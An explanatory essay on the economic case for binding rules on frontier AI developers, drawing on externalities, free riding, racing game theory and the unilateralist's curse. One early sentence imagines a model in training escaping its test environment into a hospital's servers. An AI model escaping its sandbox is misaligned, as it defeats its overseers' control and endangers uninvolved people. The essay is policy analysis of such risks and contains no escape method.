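# The collective action argument for regulating frontier AI: why society-wide harms differ from local accidents

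## Externalities, collective action and the difference between local and society-wide harm

The collective action argument for regulating frontier AI is that the companies building the most capable AI systems will, if left to themselves, take less care than the rest of society would want, and that only rules binding all of them can correct this. The argument applies even if no one is reckless or stupid. A company whose product harms the customer who bought it usually hears about it and loses money, so it has a reason to fix the fault. But when the harm is spread across society, the company bears only a small part of it, and a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't.

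Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks across many subjects, unlike a program built only to read X-rays. A model can lose the label within a year or so as more capable ones appear. The firms that make frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

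A frontier model can cause harm before anyone has bought it. In training, a developer has the model attempt tasks repeatedly, sometimes with access to a computer. A model that got out of its test environment and into a hospital's servers would hurt people who have no dealings with the developer. Staff also use new models inside the company before release, and a serious mistake or a theft at that stage can do damage too. Most of the everyday pressure on a firm to behave well comes from customers, through lost sales, refunds and bad reviews, but a model in training has no customers yet.

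### Costs that land on someone else

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not reflected in what the actor pays or earns. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou described the typical case, in which one person sells a service to another and incidentally harms others, who cannot make him compensate them. One of his examples is factory smoke, which in a large town damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on laundry, cleaning and lighting. The factory does not pay these costs, so its owner has little reason to prevent the smoke, even where prevention would cost less than the damage.

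Externalities can also be good. Pigou's examples include lighthouses, which guide ships that never pay a toll, and above all scientific research, because the public often gets most of the value of a discovery. A developer that finds and publishes a way to make models safer is in the same position as Pigou's researcher.

Not every loss to an outsider is a cost to society, though. *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?*, an explainer from the American Institute for Economic Research, repeats the economist George Stigler's definition of an externality as any effect on a person who had no part in the decision. Read literally, that would include a canal company's loss of traffic to a new railway. Pigou thought it a fallacy to treat such losses as a cost to society, since customers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices. By the same reasoning, a software firm that loses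 business to a better AI model has suffered a real loss, but not the kind the collective action argument relies on.

Pigou also made a distinction similar to the one between local and society-wide harm. Some mismatches arise between two people who have a contract. For example, a tenant farmer near the end of his lease may take so much out of the soil that yields stay low for years. A better lease, with compensation for damage, can correct much of that. Factory smoke, however, harms people who have no contract with the factory, so changing the contract between the factory and its customers won't protect them. For such cases Pigou looked to the state, which can tax the harmful activity or subsidise the useful one, and sometimes has to take direct control, as in town planning.

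Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists had moved too quickly from harm to taxes. His example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. The farmer loses three tons a year with two steers in the herd and six tons with three. A ton sells for a dollar, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him at least $3 more than its other costs. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, which the cattle-raiser gives up if he keeps it. Either way, keeping the steer costs him $3, so the law affects which neighbour is richer but not the size of the herd.

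This works if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. In practice the parties have to find each other, make their terms known, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbours can manage that, but it is mostly impractical for a town affected by smoke, and Coase named smoke as a case where direct regulation might well do better than the market.

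A society-wide harm from AI is even harder to settle by bargaining, because millions of people would each have to strike a deal with the developer. People who do not know that a model puts them at risk have no reason to negotiate, and people not yet born cannot. Even those who do know would face a problem that the philosopher David Hume described in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he backs out, but a thousand neighbours will not agree because each looks for an excuse and "would lay the whole burden on others".

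Coase also gives supporters of regulation reasons for caution. He argued that harm is reciprocal, since protecting the farmer's crops means the cattle-raiser produces less meat. Restraining an AI developer likewise deprives people of whatever the model would have done for them. He also pointed out that regulators are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors, so sometimes the best response to a harm is to do nothing. On his account, the failure of bargaining is a reason to consider rules, but whether a particular rule is worth having depends on how well it would work in practice.

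### Public goods and free riders

Hume's meadow is an early example of what economists now call a public good. Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined one as a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once any member has it. National defence is the usual example. A lower risk of an AI-caused disaster also fits the definition, because nobody could limit the protection to the people who had paid for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety, because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit.

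Free riding means enjoying the benefit of other people's restraint or spending without contributing. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, explains it with a city subway. Everyone wants the subway to exist, but each passenger would do better by skipping the fare so long as most others pay. He was writing about the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. He argued that a laboratory that ignored the letter could get ahead of those that complied and still benefit from their caution. The public good in this example is safety. Juvshik also calls AI itself a public good, but it doesn't fit Olson's definition because a company can easily refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay.

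Free riding is one source of collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. A conflict of interests causes these problems. Two friends who miss each other because they went to different cathedrals have no such conflict, so one message would solve their problem. According to the encyclopedia entry, a free rider problem can also exist without any free riders. If every passenger expects the others to dodge the fare, the city never builds the subway, and nobody rides. So the absence of obvious free riders in an industry is poor evidence that its incentives are sound.

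Olson argued that, contrary to a common assumption, people in a large group won't act on a shared interest, even when they are rational and agree completely about what they want, unless somebody compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. In small groups, he argued, some voluntary action does occur, though usually less than would be best for the members. Frontier AI involves both kinds of group, since there are a few developers and a very large public.

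### Five developers and one precaution

Suppose five developers can each take a precaution that costs $10 million. Each time one of them takes it, all five developers, including the one that paid, save $4 million each, and people outside the industry save $30 million in total. These figures are invented.

A developer deciding alone declines because the cost of 10 exceeds its own gain of 4. Five developers deciding together would agree because their joint gain is 20. Anyone deciding for society as a whole would weigh the same cost against a gain of 50.

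The industry gains if every developer takes the precaution, but each developer does better by not taking it. If all five take it, each spends 10, saves 20 and comes out 10 ahead. If only four take it, the fifth saves 16 and spends nothing. A developer that takes it alone loses 6. In general, if *k* of the other developers take the precaution, a developer nets 4(*k* + 1) − 10 by taking it and 4*k* by not taking it. Not taking it is better by 6, whatever the value of *k*. All five therefore decline and end up with 0, when each could have had 10.

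This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other side does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). A promise to take the precaution is weak protection, because a developer still gains 6 by breaking it. If each developer expected to face a penalty of more than 6, taking the precaution would become the better choice. Policing also costs money, so a group that relies on penalties pays more for its public good than a group of willing contributors would.

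The incentives change if the precaution works only when all five developers take it, because any one careless developer can set off the disaster by itself. Suppose each developer saves 20 when all five take it. A developer that expects the other four to spend 10 on the precaution does best by joining them, since it comes out 10 ahead, against 0 if it stays out. If it expects even one of them to stay out, it does best to stay out too, because its 10 would be wasted. It is therefore stable for all five to take the precaution and also stable for none to take it, and the outcome depends on what the developers believe about one another.

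Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the ranking given in *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), each player most prefers joint cooperation, then being the only one to defect, then joint defection, and finally being the only one to cooperate. (In the example above, the second and third tie at 0.) In a prisoner's dilemma the first two are swapped, which changes the remedy. Developers in an assurance game need good reason to believe each other, so openness and inspection may solve most of the problem, whereas developers in a prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to cheat even if they trusted the others completely. Trust can also fail where the payoffs favour cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding reports from experiments that people sometimes refuse to contribute to a shared good purely because they hate to be the sucker on whom others ride free.

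Whichever game they are in, five developers have a fair chance of reaching an agreement. Olson called a group of this size "intermediate" because no member gains enough to pay for the good alone, but there are few enough members that each notices what the others do. He wrote only that in such groups the good "may, or equally well may not, be obtained", and that it never is without some coordination. If one developer were big enough to save 12 from the precaution, it would pay the 10 itself, even if the other four paid nothing. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might play this role for AI safety, but that states acting separately may also set off more racing.

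If the five developers agree, they close the gap between what suits one developer and what suits the industry, but not the gap between what suits the industry and what suits everyone else. When the precaution costs 10, the second gap doesn't affect the decision, because the developers take the precaution for their own benefit of 20 and outsiders receive their 30 as a by-product. When it costs 30, the developers turn it down even if they cooperate fully, because it is worth only 20 to them, although it is worth 50 to society. A developer acting alone will take precautions that cost less than 4, and an agreement adds those that cost between 4 and 20. For precautions that cost between 20 and 50, someone has to take the benefit to outsiders into account.

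In principle, the outsiders could jointly pay for the precaution. But if the 30 is $30 million and there are 300 million of them, each stands to save only ten cents, which is too little to make organising worthwhile. Olson showed that larger groups also have higher organising costs, and he called such groups "latent". He also warned that a public good for the firms in an industry may be bad for society, as a tariff is. Firms have a common interest in higher prices as well as in safety, so five AI companies that meet to agree on precautions could also agree to raise prices.

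Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how some groups have, under certain conditions, managed shared resources without the state, even when anyone could use them up. But people who overuse a common resource are among those who suffer when it runs out, so they are more like the five developers than the outsiders. Her findings give some hope for an industry agreement, but much less for closing the wider gap.

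The gap is wider when a harm falls on future generations. The encyclopedia entry describes climate change as a free rider problem among nations, which persist for centuries and all end up worse off, but says it may not be a collective action problem among individuals, because people alive now can leave the harm to later generations. Even an agreement among everyone alive could exclude most of the victims of such a harm.

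The result of the example depends on its proportions. If a precaution also made the model more useful, the developer's own saving might be 12 instead of 4, and the developer would take the precaution without outside pressure. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures involve advancing what models can do. The argument is strongest for precautions whose only benefit to the developer is a lower risk.

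### Telling a local accident from a society-wide harm

How much of a harm falls on outsiders depends on the kind of harm. A local accident is limited in scale, traceable to one product, and falls on the user or on identifiable bystanders who can be compensated. A society-wide harm is so large, so widely spread or so hard to trace that nobody can make those who caused it bear most of the cost. Five tests help to distinguish the two.

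Five questions help distinguish local harm from society-wide harm. The first is who gets hurt. A user can complain, cancel and point to a contract, while a member of the public can do little of that. The second is whether anyone can trace the harm to a particular model and developer, because otherwise nobody can be made to pay for it. The third is whether the developer could pay. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds no further deterrence once the damages exceed that amount (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof). The fourth is whether anyone can undo the harm. A firm can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a model that strangers have copied onto thousands of computers. The fifth is whether the developer learns of the problem in time to fix it. Engineers make most products safe by watching small failures and correcting them, which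 works badly for a harm that arrives all at once or builds up for years before anyone notices.

In one imagined case, an AI bookkeeping tool misreads a column of figures and a dental practice overpays its tax by $8,000. In another, a small group strips the safeguards from a freely available model and uses it to help make a contagious virus, which spreads to forty countries.

| Test | Bookkeeping error | Engineered epidemic |
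|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt? | The practice that bought the tool | Millions of people, nearly all of whom never used the model |
| Can anyone trace it? | Yes, from the tool's records | Perhaps not, if several models could have given the same help |
| Could the developer pay? | Easily | No, the losses exceed the value of the company |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, with a corrected tax return | No |
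| Does the developer learn in time? | Yes, from a complaint within weeks | No, the first warning is the outbreak |

Each test is a matter of degree, and the tests can give different results. If a chatbot's medical advice kills one patient, the death is irreversible, but the accident is still local because the victim and the product are known and the company can pay the family. A harder case falls between local and society-wide harm. Suppose a coding assistant writes the same security flaw into the software of several thousand firms, and thieves use it to steal personal data. Most of the victims are customers of those firms and have never heard of the assistant. Investigators could trace the flaw with some effort, and the developer could pay for part of the damage. A patch would fix the flaw but not recover the stolen data. Whether the developer learns of the flaw in time depends on luck,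 because the first thief to find it could break into one firm or into all of them on the same night.

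## The argument for common rules, premise by premise

The case for binding rules on frontier AI combines several claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. In order, they are:

1. Some harms from frontier AI fall mostly on people other than the developer and its customers.
2. Markets and courts make the developer bear only part of the cost of those harms.
3. Precautions against them cost a developer money, speed or market position.
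4. Each developer therefore takes fewer precautions than the developers would choose if they decided together.
5. One developer's caution does not remove a risk that any other developer can create.
6. Rules should therefore bind every frontier developer.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical, so evidence could refute them. Premise 4 is mainly conceptual, though its logic holds only under certain conditions. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement, because facts about incentives cannot settle how much progress people should give up for safety.

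Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made most of this argument early on in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, when all three were affiliated with OpenAI. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a current version in the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk but recommend no policies, so their report supports the early premises and leaves the conclusion open.

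### Who gets hurt and who pays

Premise 1 would be false if frontier AI mostly hurt the people who chose to use it. Askell and colleagues give examples of harm to other people. When a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants, the bias harms the defendants rather than the court. Workers who lose their jobs to automation may not be the people who gain from it. Bengio and colleagues cite sexual images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim psychologically and socially. This example shows harm to an outsider but not society-wide harm, because a court could often identify and compensate the victim.

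One reply is that every technology harms some outsiders, and that AI will also help many people who pay nothing for it. If those benefits are larger than the harms, a tax on AI as a whole could leave society worse off. But how much AI to build and how carefully to build it are separate decisions. A factory that makes cheap medicine should still fit a smoke filter if the filter costs less than the smoke damage it prevents. The argument requires only that developers skip some precautions that are worth more to society than they cost.

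Premise 2 would be false if buyers knew exactly how safe each product was and courts made companies pay for all the damage they did to others. Even a company interested only in profit would then take the right amount of care. Askell and colleagues explained why AI does not meet these conditions. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, and waiting to see which systems fail is dangerous when a failure could be catastrophic. When people lose trust in what they read online, no single company is responsible. A very large loss could exceed what a developer and its insurer can pay.

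Bengio and colleagues add that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the companies that build applications on it and the people who use them. They are uncertain whether existing liability law can handle these problems. How much of the cost the developer bears is an empirical question and may vary from one harm to another.

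Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also want to be first to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If that is right, courts or insurers could also make AI developers behave better without a detailed safety code, provided they could charge developers for enough of the harm.

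### What caution costs a developer

The costs in premise 3 include the staff and time that testing takes, the usefulness a self-driving car loses under a lower speed limit, and the sale a company loses by refusing to build an intrusive facial recognition system. The largest cost may be failing to reach the market first. Askell and colleagues note that the first company can win customers who then find it expensive to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals. Bengio and colleagues warn that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

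Premise 3 is much weaker if being first brings little advantage, which Askell and colleagues admitted was possible. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. They cited researchers who argue that late movers often do better, and described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. A company far ahead of its rivals also has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind.

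To get from these costs to premise 4, suppose one company cuts its testing to move faster. It becomes more likely to finish first, so its rivals cut their own testing to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before but with riskier systems, and all of them would have preferred that no one cut testing.

This reasoning assumes that the companies cannot make an enforceable agreement and that each of them would prefer the safer outcome. The second assumption may fail. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a developer that expects to win may rationally prefer the race to an agreement that limits or shares its gains. The paper also notes that a hasty winner can lose control of its system and that nobody knows in advance who will win. But a developer can act on unjustified confidence. If it feels sure of winning, it will see a common rule as a burden, while its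 more doubtful rivals may welcome the rule as a way out of the race.

A collective action problem among companies does not by itself justify help from the public, as Olson's warning about tariffs implies. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which leaves the companies worse off but their customers better off. The public has reason to want companies to cooperate on safety only because a failure to cooperate hurts people outside the industry, so premise 4 still depends on premise 1.

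### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues were less interested in new laws than in how companies could cooperate, and they identified five factors that help. Take two developers, each of which can be careful or cut corners. A developer gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it does better to be careful when

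*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

High trust means a higher *p*. The other factors change the payoffs. Shared upside raises *a*, low exposure raises *b*, low advantage lowers *c*, and shared downside lowers *d*. The table uses invented payoffs, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | How likely must the rival be to take care? |
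|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | −6 | 12 | 0 | No probability is high enough |
| Low advantage: customers avoid a developer that cuts corners | 10 | −6 | 6 | 0 | More than 60% |
| Low exposure: a careful developer loses less ground | 10 | −2 | 6 | 0 | More than 33% |
| Shared upside: safer products attract more buyers | 14 | −2 | 6 | 0 | More than 20% |
| Shared downside: a careless industry loses public trust | 14 | −2 | 6 | −3 | Any probability will do |

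The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone cannot help. In the second row, cooperation is possible but needs a fair amount of trust. In the last row, a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does. A legal penalty for cutting corners lowers *c* and *d*, the same payoffs that pressure from customers affects.

Askell and colleagues also thought that a single round of this game makes the prospects look too bleak. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats. But if AI advances very quickly, one release might decide the race before anyone can retaliate. They also admitted that their model leaves out some common difficulties. Companies can be careful to different degrees, may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its word, and may spend too little on safety because they don't foresee the consequences.

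Even when the companies cooperate, they will aim for the level of safety that suits them, as in the earlier example of five developers. For this reason, *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of how regulators could reward safer AI, concludes that when outsiders bear some of the harm, voluntary safety agreements cannot replace government targets that apply to every company.

### Why one careful developer is not enough

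Premise 5 concerns shared hazards, meaning risks of disaster that any one developer can raise and that all developers and the public bear. How much one developer's caution achieves depends on the hazard. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster by accident. If one of them stops, the total risk falls from about 4.9 percent to about 3.9 percent, provided its rivals do not speed up in response. But a terrorist who wants help making a virus needs only one model that will provide it. Four developers that refuse achieve very little if the fifth one's model is just as capable and has weak safeguards.

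The premise would be false if one developer were so far ahead that nobody else could create the same risk for years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) collects cases that suggest leads are usually shorter. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that researchers could apply to use. Within a week, people had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it on many tests. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years, but cautioned that their cases were not necessarily typical.

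"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" bases its case for regulation on three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and models spread rapidly. The paper describes self-regulation as a useful first step because voluntary standards give later laws something to build on. But it argues that self-regulation would probably not be enough without government action, such as creating an authority that could find and punish developers that ignored the standards.

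Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues gave more direct reasons for not relying on self-regulation in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They cited weak market incentives and harms too large for developers to pay for, and added that democratic governments should have a say in how a technology likely to transform society is developed and used. This last reason would apply even if every developer took the right amount of care.

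Premise 5 also creates a problem for the conclusion, because if a risk remains for as long as anyone can create it, a law in one country does not remove the risk from developers in other countries. Askell and colleagues noted that AI companies can generally relocate easily. A national rule may still be worthwhile if it covers most of the leading developers or delays the danger. The conclusion also assumes that the rules would do more good than harm, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that badly designed rules could hold back safety research.

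### If everyone dies, the developer dies too

One objection to the whole argument is that a rational developer that knew all the facts would have no reason to race towards disaster. If an AI system killed everyone, the people who built it, own it and invested in it would die too. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke, they could not escape the harm. On this view, developers who race anyway must be misjudging the danger.

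On this view, the real problem is that nobody can reliably predict what widespread use of AI will do over several decades, so society needs research into its likely effects. A tax or an equivalent rule could correct developers' incentives if the problem were instead that they harm others.

Askell and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They wrote that companies will not treat a widespread disaster as an externality if it also harms them or their customers, but could still give it too little weight. Invented figures can illustrate how much companies might underweight such a disaster.

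Suppose a developer can earn an extra $2 billion by skipping a safety check, and that this slightly raises the chance of human extinction. The people who own and run the company value everything they would lose, including their own lives, at $500 billion. If they think only of themselves, they come out ahead as long as the added risk is below 1 in 250. Valuing the lives of all eight billion people at $1 million each makes the loss $8,000 trillion. For humanity, a gain of $2 billion then justifies an added risk of at most 1 in 4 million. Even if the total gain to society were $200 billion, the limit would be 1 in 40,000. So even a rational, self-interested developer with perfect information would take many gambles that are terrible for everyone else.

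The objection is stronger when the risk is high. If skipping the check added a 1 in 100 chance of extinction, the owners would expect to lose $5 billion for a gain of $2 billion, so they would keep the check for their own sake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that self-interest can favour a pause once the potential cost of a catastrophe outweighs what a country expects to gain from the race, and that two closely matched rivals may both find it rational to pause. But a country stands to lose its whole population, so it counts far more of the damage than a company would.

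A careless rival can undermine even this kind of restraint. Suppose the rival will skip the check whatever the developer does, and its system is just as dangerous. The developer then gives up $2 billion by holding back and saves nobody, including itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals whose choices to lead or follow do not depend on the size of the disaster, while a planner acting for both would count the loss twice. The objection also covers only disasters that harm the developer, and an epidemic could kill ten million people without doing so.

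The objection's point about ignorance is harder to answer. Askell and colleagues agreed that an overconfident company may skip important precautions, and that even people who understand a system's technical details may be unable to measure its risks. Expert estimates of those risks vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. These estimates cannot all be right, and a developer will act on its own.

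More research would help, but the same incentives affect who does it. Like Pigou's researcher, a developer that studies the dangers of AI and publishes the results gives much of the benefit to others, including its rivals. It may also have commercial reasons to withhold bad findings. Bengio and colleagues treat gaps in scientific understanding and market failures as separate problems, and point out that bad incentives can persist even after the evidence is available.

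Ignorance about the harm therefore doesn't remove the case for common rules, but it affects which rules make sense. A government would need a good estimate of the harm to set a tax at the right level, and nobody has one. A requirement to test models and report the results would produce some of the missing knowledge, and it would stop a developer from saving money by skipping the tests.

### Five careful developers and one bad release

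Honest mistakes can cause a collective problem even among developers who want only what is best for humanity. Suppose five such developers have each built a model that would cause a disaster if released. Each tests its own model and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41 percent.

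The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, and the most optimistic judgement is often mistaken. The problem grows with the size of the group, and with ten developers the chance of a disastrous release rises to 65 percent. To bring the total risk for five developers back down to 10 percent, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2 percent.

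These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all five developers relied on the same test, they would all miss the same flaws, and the chance of a release would be only 10 percent. Real developers probably fall somewhere in between, since they share many methods but not all of their data or staff.

Pooling their judgements would help if their errors were independent. If all five assessed every model, and a release needed approval from at least three, the chance of approving a disastrous model would fall below 1 percent. Voting would not help with a flaw that everyone's tests missed.

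Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the group would block 41 percent of safe releases. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to decide together, but it doesn't show that the group should always follow its most cautious member.

### Which steps need selfish developers

To study a worst case, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not find this plausible, and warned that treating companies this way could help make it true. Much of the argument holds without the assumption.

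The claims about who gets hurt and how much of the cost the developer bears don't depend on the developer's motives, but the step from unpaid costs to too little care does. A developer that valued strangers as highly as its own shareholders would take every precaution it knew to be worthwhile, even if nobody paid it to. Unpaid costs alone therefore lead to too little care only if developers favour themselves to some degree, though they need not be indifferent to strangers. In the extinction example, owners who gave a stranger's life a thousandth of its full value would still accept an added risk of about 1 in 4,000, roughly a thousand times the limit for humanity as a whole.

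Competition can also make well-intentioned developers less careful. A generous developer that loses its customers and investors to a careless one will have less influence over which systems people use, so it may cut some precautions to keep up. Concern for others can even make a developer race harder. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the players with the most reason to hurry are those who worry most about disaster and think their rival's safeguards are worse than their own. They may believe this even when their own safety work is poor.

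The unilateralist's curse can arise even when no developer is selfish, because each decides separately and with imperfect judgement. It also calls for a different remedy, since a fine for causing harm will deter a developer that knows it is risking other people's lives but may do little to stop one that believes its model is safe and so expects never to pay. An independent review before release could catch the error if that developer is wrong.

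## Mathematical models of developers racing under a shared risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, began this line of work by modeling how the value of being first can weaken a developer's reasons to take care. Economists returned to the question in 2026 with models in which a disaster caused by one developer also ruins the others. In these models, even a purely selfish firm has some reason to slow down without a law, and the models help to show when that reason is strong enough. Experiments can test whether real people would behave the same way.

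### How much safety a month of delay must buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps that share constant throughout the period. It spends a fixed 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

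Delay lowers the danger in one way and raises it in another. Safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, and in Gan's baseline a year of their work cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But developers also spend more months at each dangerous level. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would only add exposure, and developers would have no reason to slow down, even together.

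Gan measures the danger by its hazard, the monthly rate at which disaster happens if it hasn't happened already. Hazards add up over time, so 1 percent a month for a year comes to 0.12, which means about an 11 percent chance of disaster. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces this total. If *V* is 0.01, the extra month makes each developer about 1 percent more likely to survive and collect its profits.

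Suppose a common rule delays all *N* developers by a month. Each gets its profits a month later, which costs it a fraction *r* of their value, where *r* is the monthly discount rate. In return its chance of surviving to collect them rises by a fraction *V*. The developers gain from the delay if

*V* ≥ *r*.

Now suppose one developer delays alone. It still loses *r*, but it produces only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the total falls by only *V*/*N*. The delay is worthwhile for that developer only if *V*/*N* ≥ *r*, or

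*V* ≥ *Nr*.

When one developer pays for a precaution, its rivals get the same reduction in danger without paying for it, as four of the five developers did in the earlier example.

A developer that delays alone may also lose a prize, such as commercial leadership, to a rival that arrives sooner. Let Π be the value of the prize and *B* the value of each developer's business without it. The prize then makes up a share π = Π/(Π + *NB*) of everything the industry stands to earn. How much speed matters depends on κ, the strength of the contest: each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e* to the power κ. When the developers are level, a month's delay costs one of them a further fraction κπ(*N* − 1)/*N* of its expected earnings. Adding this to *r* and multiplying by *N*, as before, gives

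*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The prize doesn't appear in the condition for a common rule because the developers all arrive together and one of them wins it anyway.

Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent a month, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, so a year's head start over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of the prize from 33 to 55 percent. Under a common rule, the developers accept a month's delay if it removes 0.25 percent of hazard. A developer deciding alone, with no prize for speed, requires 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent. The prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percentage points. The total is 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3, and is 33 times what the three would require if they decided together.

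### From the hurdle to the outcome

In Gan's baseline, a month of delay removes less hazard as developers slow down. Developers therefore keep slowing until *V* falls to their hurdle, so those with a low hurdle slow down a great deal.

| Who sets the pace | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all three | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
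| Each developer, no prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer, prize for speed | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule in the table nearly bans capability research. The period still ends after 69 months because the developers' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot of computing. A government would struggle to impose such a strict rule. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best possible outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

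The prize's share of the excess risk depends on what one removes first. In the table, removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would remove. Suppose instead that each developer still competes for the prize but counts all of the hazard that its own research adds. Its hurdle is then *r* + κπ(*N* − 1)/*N*, or 2.75 percent, and the risk is 33 percent. Removing the prize after that accounts for only 39 percent of the 69 points. The prize's average share over the two orders is about 65 percent.

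Both calculations are correct, because the two forces multiply each other. If a developer counts only a third of the hazard, this has the same effect on its decisions as tripling everything it gains from speed, including the prize. A policy that addressed either force alone could therefore achieve a lot.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, and Gan calls them illustrative. He also assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chose the strength of the contest, κ, to produce that result instead of measuring it. The exercise therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it is not evidence that competition is that strong.

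With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. The fitting method fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the externality alone are then enough to push developers past the assumed speed. It also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

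A more important limit for the collective action argument is that Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint profits, without counting what the public would lose in a catastrophe. The model therefore measures how far one developer's interests differ from the industry's, but not how far the industry's differ from the public's. Including the public's losses would favour an even slower pace, while including its gains from getting better AI sooner would favour a faster one.

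### One developer slows down alone

Gan also calculated what happens if one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent while its rivals remain free to choose. The rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 6 percent. The lone developer therefore achieves 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. With a milder cut, to 10 percent, that share is 30 percent.

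An 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe is significant, but under Gan's formula for the contest, the developer's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty. A promise by all three to go slowly would not hold either, for the same reason as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

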